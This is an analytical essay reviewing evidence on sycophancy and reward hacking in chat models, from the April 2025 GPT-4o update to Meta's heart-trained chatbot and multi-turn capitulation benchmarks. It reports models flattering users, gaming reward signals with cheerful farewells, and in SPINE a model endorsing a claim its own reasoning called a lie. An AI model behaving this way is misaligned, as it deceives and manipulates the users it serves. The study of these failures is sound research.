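On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

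OpenAI builds an update by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them in one model. It trains that model on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and are liked by users. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

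OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flattering reply scores 3 points more than an honest one on the thumbs data, but 1 point less on the primary reward. The table shows flattery's overall lead for two weights on the thumbs data, with the remaining weight on the primary reward. In the last column, other changes have made the primary reward slightly more lenient.

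| Weight on thumbs data | Flattery loses 1 point on the primary reward | Flattery loses 0.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.33 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | +0.04 |

Neither change alone makes flattery the better-paid reply, but both together do. A developer who tested them separately would see no problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and most of the results were encouraging. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one of the handful of candidates in the A/B tests, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

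Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model at length, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it relied on users' reactions when it decided to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

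It isn't clear why people in the A/B test liked a model that so many others complained about within days. The critics may have been an unusual minority. Or users may enjoy one flattering reply but become irritated after many, or after seeing screenshots in which the model flatters everyone else too. OpenAI leaned towards this second explanation in its first post, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

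### How much of it was the thumbs?

OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this likely amplified the shift. It also says that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company concluded more firmly in private that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account mentions training the same update again without the thumbs signal, which would settle whether that signal contributed to the shift.

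Some evidence also suggests that the April signal was not solely to blame. OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. In March, before HH existed as a product, he and other leaders were getting puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

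User signals could still have contributed to the earlier problem. In its first post, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so the April signal added to an existing practice. Another signal came from users' choices between two replies shown side by side. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported on the company's use of such data. In the excerpts that ziyunli posted under the article's title, people involved in the training say that ChatGPT showed these comparisons millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

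According to the same excerpts, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals performed little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Users still liked the model, and engineers kept relying on the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This makes user feedback a plausible cause of both the March and the April behaviour. But the evidence is a newspaper's account of what insiders remember, and it does not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without user signals.

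Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show what a particular reward signal did, because some began before the April update and there is no comparison group.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating. Some users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI then gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers preferred GPT-4o and needed more time to move their work elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, almost a year after the episode, but developers could still use it through its programming interface.

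The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day by the time of its retirement. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. The protests over its removal show that some users wanted the style that others had found absurd.

### Hearts at the end of a conversation

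Meta ran a much cleaner experiment on its chatbot Meta AI, whose users can give a reply a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one reward model on these hearts and produced three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to that reward in training.

They chose hearts because people who gave more of them were more likely to stay. If a new user's share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that they were still active in their second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These are correlations, and cheerful people might both give more hearts and keep using the product.

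Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the team oversampled messages with hearts until they made up 10% of the million training examples. The reward model took up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message and the reply as input, and predicted whether the reply would get a heart. When the team used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores.

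The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate replies and trained on the best. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The heart counts in the table assume a baseline of exactly one per thousand, as the team's own calculation does.

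| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Violations on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The larger gain is hard to explain by chance, but the smaller one is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may send dozens.

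Helpfulness scores fell by about 5% and 16%, but these percentages are difficult to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The differences between scores are more meaningful. By the formula that links scores to preferences, a gap of 0.25 implies that people would pick the original model's reply about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. Nobody asked users whether they had received less help, so the conclusion that the loss is real but modest depends on the helpfulness model being right about people's preferences.

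One chatbot said goodbye more often after the team trained it to raise its score from a reward model that predicted heart reactions. Users often give a heart as they leave, to end the conversation warmly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, so the reward model gave farewells higher scores.

Users have usually decided to leave before the chatbot says goodbye. A satisfied user says thank you, the chatbot wishes them a lovely evening, and they tap the heart. The goodbye accompanies the user's satisfaction but may not have caused it. In one of the team's examples, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting. In another, a user types gibberish and the chatbot says goodbye, turn after turn. Both versions trained on heart reactions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

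The word "bye" can account for only a little of the gain. If farewells doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts, but the observed increase was 28%. Most of the rest presumably came from tone. The heart-trained models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their replies did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

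The training worked in the sense that real users sent more hearts. The premature goodbyes were a separate failure. Such a goodbye would score well with the reward model, but the user who received it probably wouldn't have sent a heart. This places the error in how the reward model extrapolated from sincere reactions. Users did reward the cheerful tone, and whether it was a fault depends on what it replaced.

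### Training for engagement

Companion apps had been training for engagement before either of these cases. In 2023 Chai, whose users chat with AI characters, reported that conversations became longer when a reward model trained on users' behaviour picked the most engaging of several candidate replies. The experiments treated a continued conversation as success, which is nearly the reverse of the habit that Meta encouraged by training on hearts.

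*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger effort at Meta, which trained 15 generations of a model for the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta deployed the other eight by April 2025. Each round began with people's conversations with the previous version. Trained annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, a reward model learned from those comparisons, and Meta trained the next version on the reward model's scores.

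The team measured success in seven-day A/B tests, with two numbers:

- Breadth is the average share of the test's periods in which a user engaged at all.
- Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once.

Measuring both breadth and depth is useful because depth alone would rise if a new version drove away casual users and kept the devoted ones. Seven of the eight deployed versions did better than the version they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These gains came only partly from better conversation, as letting the characters generate images added 1.7% to breadth in one test.

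The team's stated goal was engagement, so a more engaging model doesn't count as a departure from what the developers intended. That leaves open whether more engagement was good for users. The metrics that Nie and colleagues list cover adherence to a character's description, refusals, safety and style, but not users' well-being.

### Version 12

In one failed deployment, version 12 left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%. Before release, it had looked unusually strong. On prompts from real users, the reward model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%.

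Nie and colleagues conclude that they optimised version 12 too hard, to the point where the reward model's scores were unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat anything above 65% as a warning, and check whether results on the two sets of prompts disagree. This approach is sensible, but it is based on very few failures.

The team also noticed that version 12 used too many emojis and corrected this in later versions. But emojis alone don't explain the failure, because their use had already jumped in version 11, which increased depth by 18.2%.

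A side experiment with emojis gives more direct evidence of where such habits come from. The team deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues take this as confirmation that a model can pick up a habit from earlier turns in the conversation and amplify it. That may be right, but the reward model could still have given higher scores to an excitable tone in the remaining text, which tends to come with emojis.

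The reward models also quickly became less accurate on new data. One trained on annotators' judgements up to September 2024 agreed with them on 60.8% of interactive comparisons from that batch, but on only 50–51% of those from the next three batches, which is about chance. Retraining on new data raised the accuracy again. This pattern is consistent with a system whose outputs alter its own future data, but it provides very little evidence about whether *users* had changed, because the judgements came from annotators and the models that wrote the replies kept changing.

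### Four reasons not to train directly on user signals

Nie and colleagues tried several signals from users, including hearts, thumbs ratings and whether someone sent another message within ten minutes. They concluded that models of these signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Feedback comes late. Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over questions.
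- Feedback clusters at the end of conversations, where people say thank you and good night. The team connects this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings depends on what people are doing. Romantic role-play and image generation have different ratios, for example, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
- Reward models pay too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns, and too little to the latest reply.

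The last two would often be minor technical problems. If the model compares several replies to the same message, the activity and the user's earlier mood are the same for all of them, so much of the error cancels. It would not cancel if a reply could change the activity. For example, if romantic conversations get better ratings than others, a reply that nudges an ordinary chat towards romance might score well simply because it resembles a better-rated kind of conversation. A crude statistical error could then lead a chatbot to steer the user. Nie and colleagues don't report that this happened.

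The developers still use predictions of thumbs-ups and of continued conversation as extra scores in rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies and the developers keep the best ones as training examples. The chatbot learns to imitate the selected replies rather than to maximise the scores directly, so training optimises less strongly for the user signals, but it still moves the model towards what users reacted to.

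The failure of version 12 contributed to this decision. But Nie and colleagues don't say whether that version's reward included user signals, so it is safer to treat the failure as evidence about over-optimised reward models in general.

### Did any of these models learn to change users?

Training on live feedback did produce proxy aims, if the term can cover something as modest as sounding like the end of a nice conversation. The heart study is the best evidence, because only one weight differed between the versions and users were randomly assigned. The companies mostly documented flattery, cheerfulness and verbal habits. "Aim" may be too strong a word for the goodbyes, because a model that competently pursued hearts would be unlikely to say goodbye to a user who had just said hello.

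A faulty reward also explains these cases better than goal misgeneralisation, in which the policy goes wrong even though the feedback is right at every level. Thumbs ratings sometimes favoured agreeable replies, the heart model scored farewells too highly, and version 12's reward model gave high scores to replies that didn't engage people.

It is harder to say whether any model learned to *shape* its users. A chatbot might collect more hearts because its replies suit people as they are, or because weeks of warm replies have made those people fonder of it. The A/B tests measure both effects together. To separate them, Meta could have switched both groups to the same model at the end of the test. If people who had talked to the heart-trained version kept giving more hearts to identical replies, their reactions would have changed. In the notation used earlier, this compares F(y, u′) with F(y,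 u) for the same reply y. A lasting difference would show that a chatbot can change users in a way that earns it more hearts, but not that the model had learned to do so.

Engagement measures further blur the distinction between users' judgement of a chatbot and its effect on their behaviour. Users of HH came back more often, which could reflect a better assistant or a stronger habit.

The companies' training methods give some reason to doubt that the models learned strategies spanning several replies. Nie and colleagues kept the earlier conversation fixed and optimised only the final reply. Han and colleagues also trained on the best single reply to each prompt, and OpenAI similarly describes rating responses to a prompt. None of these descriptions includes a reward for how a reply affects the user's later messages.

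Selection between versions could still have favoured one that made users more attached, as in Krueger and colleagues' populations of simple learners. OpenAI picked HH partly on whether people returned each day, and Meta tested its character models over a week. But choosing among a handful of candidates, or over eight deployments, is weak selection compared with thousands of training steps, and it can only favour differences that already exist.

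Han and colleagues examined replies by hand and ran a classifier for positive tone, but they acknowledge that this method doesn't scale and could miss finer changes. It could easily miss the kind of manipulation seen in the earlier experiments with simulated users, particularly if it affected two users in a hundred. The absence of such behaviour from the published accounts is therefore mildly reassuring at best.

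### What companies disclose about user signals

Meta's publications are the more detailed. They give reward weights, list the signals the company tried and explain why it didn't apply reinforcement learning directly to those signals for its characters. Nie and colleagues call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. Their report, published in March 2026, describes deployments that ended in April 2025 and doesn't cover Meta's other products.

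OpenAI has confirmed that it rewards replies partly for pleasing users, but neither of its posts gives the weight of that reward. Information about its use of side-by-side choices comes from press reports. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in a "code red" memo in late 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an October 2025 memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of December. A business target affects which version a company chooses to release, though it isn't a training reward.

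These accounts come from two companies, and they don't establish how Anthropic, Google or xAI use ratings from their own users.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when collecting and using feedback. That should help with replies that users like at first but soon find annoying. It also lengthens the time horizon over which the model is optimised, which under Carroll and colleagues' analysis can make it worthwhile for the model to change the person whose satisfaction is being measured. OpenAI didn't explain in either post how it would distinguish users whom ChatGPT had served well from those who had merely grown attached to it.

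## Can a model drift towards pleasing the user within one conversation?

A chat model can become more agreeable during a conversation without any change to its weights. Each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, including the user's praise, objections and personal details. Training changes the policy π(y | h), the probability of reply y after history h, whereas a conversation changes only h. A new chat with an empty history therefore starts from the same behaviour as before, and other users' chats are unaffected.

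If a user complains about a correction and the model then agrees with them, the model is responding to the complaint as training had already determined it would, rather than learning from the complaint to agree. Likewise, the model in the therapy-talk experiment could still single out gameable users after training had ended, because it only needed the right cue.

Pan, Jones and colleagues gave an early account of such loops in 2024, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model receives its own earlier outputs as input during use and pursues some objective with harmful side effects.

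### When use lasts longer than training

In Monster Gridworld, the game with apples, monsters and shields, a bad aim can stay hidden until an episode runs long. When a monster hits a shielded agent, the monster and shield both disappear, so an agent that plays well runs out of monsters, often after about 25 steps.

The agent that kept collecting needless shields had trained only on episodes of that length. Shah and colleagues also trained agents on 100-step and 200-step episodes. In 200-step tests, these two agents behaved almost identically, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

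The problem was that the short episodes left out a situation that the agent's success would later create. Episode length alone was not the cause, since the 100-step agent did well in episodes twice as long as any it had trained on.

A chat model's training might have a similar gap. In a three-turn exchange, the aims "keep the user happy" and "be accurate but polite" will often produce the same replies, but they produce different ones when the user objects for the tenth time. If training contained few such conversations, it could have left the model with either aim.

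The parallel is imperfect, though. A model that writes only one reply per training episode can still see a long history in its prompt. Meta's heart-trained reward model, for example, read up to ten earlier turns. Long conversations may also be unusual in practice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 2.5 turns per user in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot queries. That average doesn't measure the length of training dialogues.

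The gridworld agent also behaved well at first, which chat models don't always do. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that models conceded users' arguments from the first turn when the users argued their case indirectly.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards sometimes work less reliably in long interactions. We would expect this from the gridworld parallel, but it would also happen if a model lost track of a long conversation.

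### Giving up a correct answer

Researchers have mostly studied drift by having a user disagree repeatedly. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In its debate setting, the model had to defend a position while the user repeated the same sentence of disagreement, with no argument. On average, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct held out for 0.83 turns and changed sides 2.63 times. The 72-billion-parameter version held out for 4.90 turns, and OpenAI's o3-mini for 4.97.

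Larger models did worse than in those results when the user's question contained a false assumption and the user kept defending it. The best model in that setting, DeepSeek-r1, held out for an average of 3.21 turns.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for up to 25 turns. A second language model played a user who was confidently wrong, never gave in and had to bring a new argument each time. This second model could see the target's last reply and choose from 24 tactics. The team used 100 questions with a false factual premise and 100 that assumed a stereotype. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the false premise or stereotype as a general truth, which ended the conversation. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by each turn.

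| Model | False premise, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The false-premise figures include two to eight conversations per model in which the model never gave the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample of 100.

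These totals show that a five-turn test misses many failures, but because cumulative totals can never fall, they don't show that a model becomes more likely to give in as the conversation goes on. Someone who tosses a coin 25 times is more likely to see heads at least once than someone who tosses it five times, even though the chance of heads on each toss is the same.

A better sign of drift would be a rising risk of collapse among the conversations where the model has not yet given way. This risk can be calculated from the published totals. With false premises, GPT-5.6 Terra gave way in 20 of the 75 remaining conversations (27%) during turns 6–10, and in 8 of the remaining 55 (15%) during turns 11–15. For all four models and both kinds of question, the risk was lower in every later block of five turns than in turns 6–10. But Gemini's risk with false premises rose from 48% in turns 2–5 to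 86% in turns 6–10.

The later decline doesn't rule out drift either. Questions on which a model readily gives way drop out first, leaving those on which it holds its answer most firmly, and this could hide a growing willingness to give way.

The results varied greatly with the kind of pressure. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had given in to 50% of false premises against the adaptive user, but only 20% against SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts. Across models, the judge recorded a weaker position after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 22% of plain objections and 20% of fallacious appeals to logic. The simulated user chose its tactics as it went, so emotional appeals may have come when the model was already wavering.

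All four models resisted pressure better on stereotypes. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training, in which developers penalise models for endorsing stereotypes but don't train them in the same way to defend a fact against someone who keeps denying it. That would be a gap in training like the one left by the short gridworld episodes. The team didn't test this explanation by training a model on longer disagreements.

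### Longer conversations and friendlier ones

Fewer studies look at conversation length separately from repeated objections, and their results conflict. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 6.99% of medical replies in multi-turn conversations and 2.53% in single-turn ones. Four of the five models followed this pattern, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed below 1% in both.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy* followed 289 five-turn conversations about contested topics. Models kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5% of them. In 26.6%, models were neutral or declined to take a side at first, then ended up agreeing with the claim under discussion. The individual shifts were more balanced, with 76 from neutral to agreement and 63 from neutral to disagreement, partly because some of the simulated users were arguing against the claim.

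Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effects of a context's length and content separately. They gave 14 models the same 3,298 questions, each designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, and varied the text that came before them. Inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 percentage points after 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding questions, but rose by between 1.70 and 2.55 points after a conversation of similar length that revealed something about a person. It rose even when the conversation came from a different person than the one asking the question.

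So a long history alone didn't make these models more agreeable, but a sociable one did slightly. Because the conversations were written in advance and the models produced only the final reply, the experiment doesn't measure any drift that builds up as a model responds to its own earlier concessions.

### Profiles and memories

A short description of the user had more effect than a long conversation. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average. It rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The effect of the user's profile shrank when 32,000 tokens of other text came between it and the question.

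*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports a similar contrast in debates. Adding even basic demographic details to the prompt made Qwen 3 235B significantly more open to the user's opinion, but adding neutral text didn't.

These profiles were synthetic, but Jain and colleagues used real ones. They had 38 students use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, and each student sent an average of 90 queries. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

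| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

The students' full conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models: 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini. One reason may be that the memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user.

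They also tried generic conversations that contained nothing about the user. These raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, whose increase with real conversations was 25. For those two models, more than half of the apparent effect of a user's history could come from having any history at all. This conflicts with the small decrease that Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw after technical text. The two studies used different models, tasks and filler text, any of which could explain the conflict.

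Stored memories can also carry an effect beyond the conversation that produced it, without any change to the model's weights. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies assistants that keep their own notes on a user. An assistant may accept a doubtful claim, write it into the user's profile and rely on the note in a later chat, where the original conversation is no longer visible. The paper calls this persistent sycophancy and provides 1,600 tasks to measure it. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests three popular memory systems across several sessions and also concludes that these systems may increase sycophancy.

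### Reasonable updating

A model is sometimes right to change its answer. A user saying "I don't think that's right" is some evidence of a mistake, and a model that never reconsidered would not correct its errors. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON-Bench because the benchmark's simulated user never gives a valid reason to reconsider, so the results can't distinguish a model that resists empty pressure from one that would also ignore a good argument.

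Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both kinds of change. He asked small open models multiple-choice questions, challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them reply before answering again. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, k the share of correct answers that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

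Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

so it helps when a is below c / (c + k). With room for long replies, Qwen3-4B started at 66% accuracy, abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. The challenge therefore raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. When Lee cut its replies off at 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3%, and its accuracy didn't improve. A test that allows only short replies can thus make useful reconsideration look like caving in.

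Other models gain much less from pushback. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen model abandoned correct answers 41.8% of the time but corrected wrong ones only 12.5% of the time. The figures for a Llama model were 43.1% and 14.0%. By Lee's formula, pushback would help these two models only if fewer than about a quarter of their first answers were correct.

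Updating is a poor explanation for the collapses in *SPINE*. Tang and colleagues found that when models collapsed on false premises and showed their reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 83% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's cases and half of Claude Sonnet 5's. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and DeepSeek agreed on turn 12. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek called agreeing a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

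Tang and colleagues infer that the model chooses to please the user. Their evidence makes it unlikely that the user had persuaded the model, at least if the written reasoning is a fair guide to what the model believed. But other causes, such as a habit of conceding after many objections, could also lead a model to repeat a user's claim that its own reasoning rejects.

### Lost context, imitation or approval

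A model might also yield to the user because it fails to keep track of the earlier conversation. Long inputs do cause problems for models. Jain and colleagues had to discard more than half of the generic conversations for Llama 4 Scout because they led it to produce nonsense. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reportedly describes gains of up to 50% in long-conversation tests on suicide and self-harm, and attributes them to models recognising when earlier turns change the meaning of a later request. If so, poor use of context explains part of the weakness in safeguards that OpenAI had acknowledged.

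Forgetting doesn't explain why a profile of the right person raised agreement when a profile of the wrong person didn't, or why 32,000 tokens of technical text slightly reduced agreement. The reasoning traces in *SPINE* don't look like forgetting either, since most of them still contained the correct position.

Imitation is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Language models continue the pattern of a text, and agreement is a common pattern in friendly conversation. This would explain why a chatty history raised agreement even when the history came from a different person. Meta's character models similarly picked up emojis from earlier turns. A model can also copy its own earlier replies, so that one concession makes the next more likely. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tests for a related problem by inserting mistakes by the assistant or the user earlier in the conversation and measuring how far performance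 falls.

Hong and colleagues found that some small models that had only been pretrained drifted less than the versions tuned for chat, the opposite of what we would expect if imitation alone caused drift. After one objection, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B kept its position in 94% of debates, compared with 45% for the chat version. However, the pretrained models tended to repeat their previous answer word for word, which is also imitation but looks like firmness. Among the largest models, the gap was tiny or reversed.

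The effect of matched profiles is consistent with an aim of winning approval, and so is another result from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. With no profile or history, models agreed inappropriately on 34.2% of questions whose wording suggested that the user wouldn't welcome disagreement, but on only 14.0% of those whose wording invited it. A model that had learned ordinary politeness would also behave this way, since people argue less with those who don't want to hear disagreement.

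The differences between models are evidence against any single explanation. For example, a profile that moved GPT-4o Mini by 21 points barely affected Claude 4.6 Opus. Several mechanisms probably operate at once, in proportions that vary between models.

### A comparison that would separate them

An experiment could test whether the user's approval causes the drift by changing only which replies the user likes. The experimenter would write a conversation about ten unrelated topics, in which the assistant agrees with the user five times and corrects them five times. In one version, the user thanks the assistant warmly after each agreement and is annoyed by each correction. A second version swaps these reactions, and a third removes them. Every version ends with the user making the same new false claim, and the model under test writes the next reply.

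| Explanation | Praise for agreement compared with praise for corrections | Reactions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of approval | More agreement when the user praised agreement | Somewhere in between |
| Imitation of tone | About the same, since both versions are equally warm | Perhaps less agreement than in either |
| Loss of earlier context | About the same | About the same |
| Reasonable updating | The same, since no reaction bears on the new claim | The same |

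Swapping the user's reactions keeps the conversation's length, the assistant's earlier replies and the amount of praise constant. Removing the reactions wouldn't be enough, because this would take away the warmth along with the approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method, which uses fixed histories and identical final questions, could include the swap with little change.

A difference between the first two versions would show that approval changes the model's behaviour, but not that the model has a general aim of pleasing the user. It might have picked up a narrower rule from the conversation, such as "do more of whatever this user thanked me for". To test for a general aim, the final question would have to require a way of pleasing the user that the earlier turns hadn't demonstrated. A blunter tone would also be a reasonable response to a user who thanks the model for corrections, since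 that user has in effect asked for frankness. But a user's dislike of being corrected doesn't make the false claim true, so the test should score whether the model endorses the claim and ignore how gently it objects.

Small details of wording could spoil the comparison. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) re-examined the SycEval benchmark, which had reported that models give way more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the objection comes afterwards. At the two mildest levels of pressure, the early objection named a particular answer and the late one didn't. Naming that answer in the late objection too made models 14 to 49 points more likely to follow the user, depending on the model and task. Once both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five cases tested. The user's thanks and complaints in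 the swapped conversations should therefore express only pleasure or annoyance, without indicating which answer was right.

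## Do conversations change users, and does the change return as feedback?

A conversation can also change the user, who may leave it with a new belief or a firmer opinion. If that change affects which replies the user likes, and developers train on users' reactions, it can also affect the next model. This loop has four links:

1. A model's reply changes the user.
2. The changed user reacts differently to later replies.
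3. Those reactions influence training, or which model people choose.
4. The next model gives more of the replies that caused the change.

The theory of influence incentives explains why training might reward such a loop, but evidence for one link in it is only weak evidence for the others. People might change their minds but rate replies as before, or rate replies differently without any developer using the ratings.

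If conversations change users and those changes affect later updates, the strength of the feedback determines whether the effect levels off or keeps growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update raises the share of flattering replies by 10 percentage points, and that users' changed reactions lead the next update to add 5 more, the one after that 2.5, and so on. The total rise would never exceed 20 points. If each update instead added 1.2 times as much as the one before, the share would keep rising until something else stopped it.

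### How often models take the user's side

The best evidence on how a model's agreement affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do.

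On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher. (The paper's text has "48% higher", but its chart plots differences from the human rate, so these appear to be percentage points.) The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

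These rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the typical model, they cover only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts. So models usually or often sided with the user when they took a side, but most of their replies didn't explicitly take one. Newer models have also been released since.

### After one conversation about a quarrel

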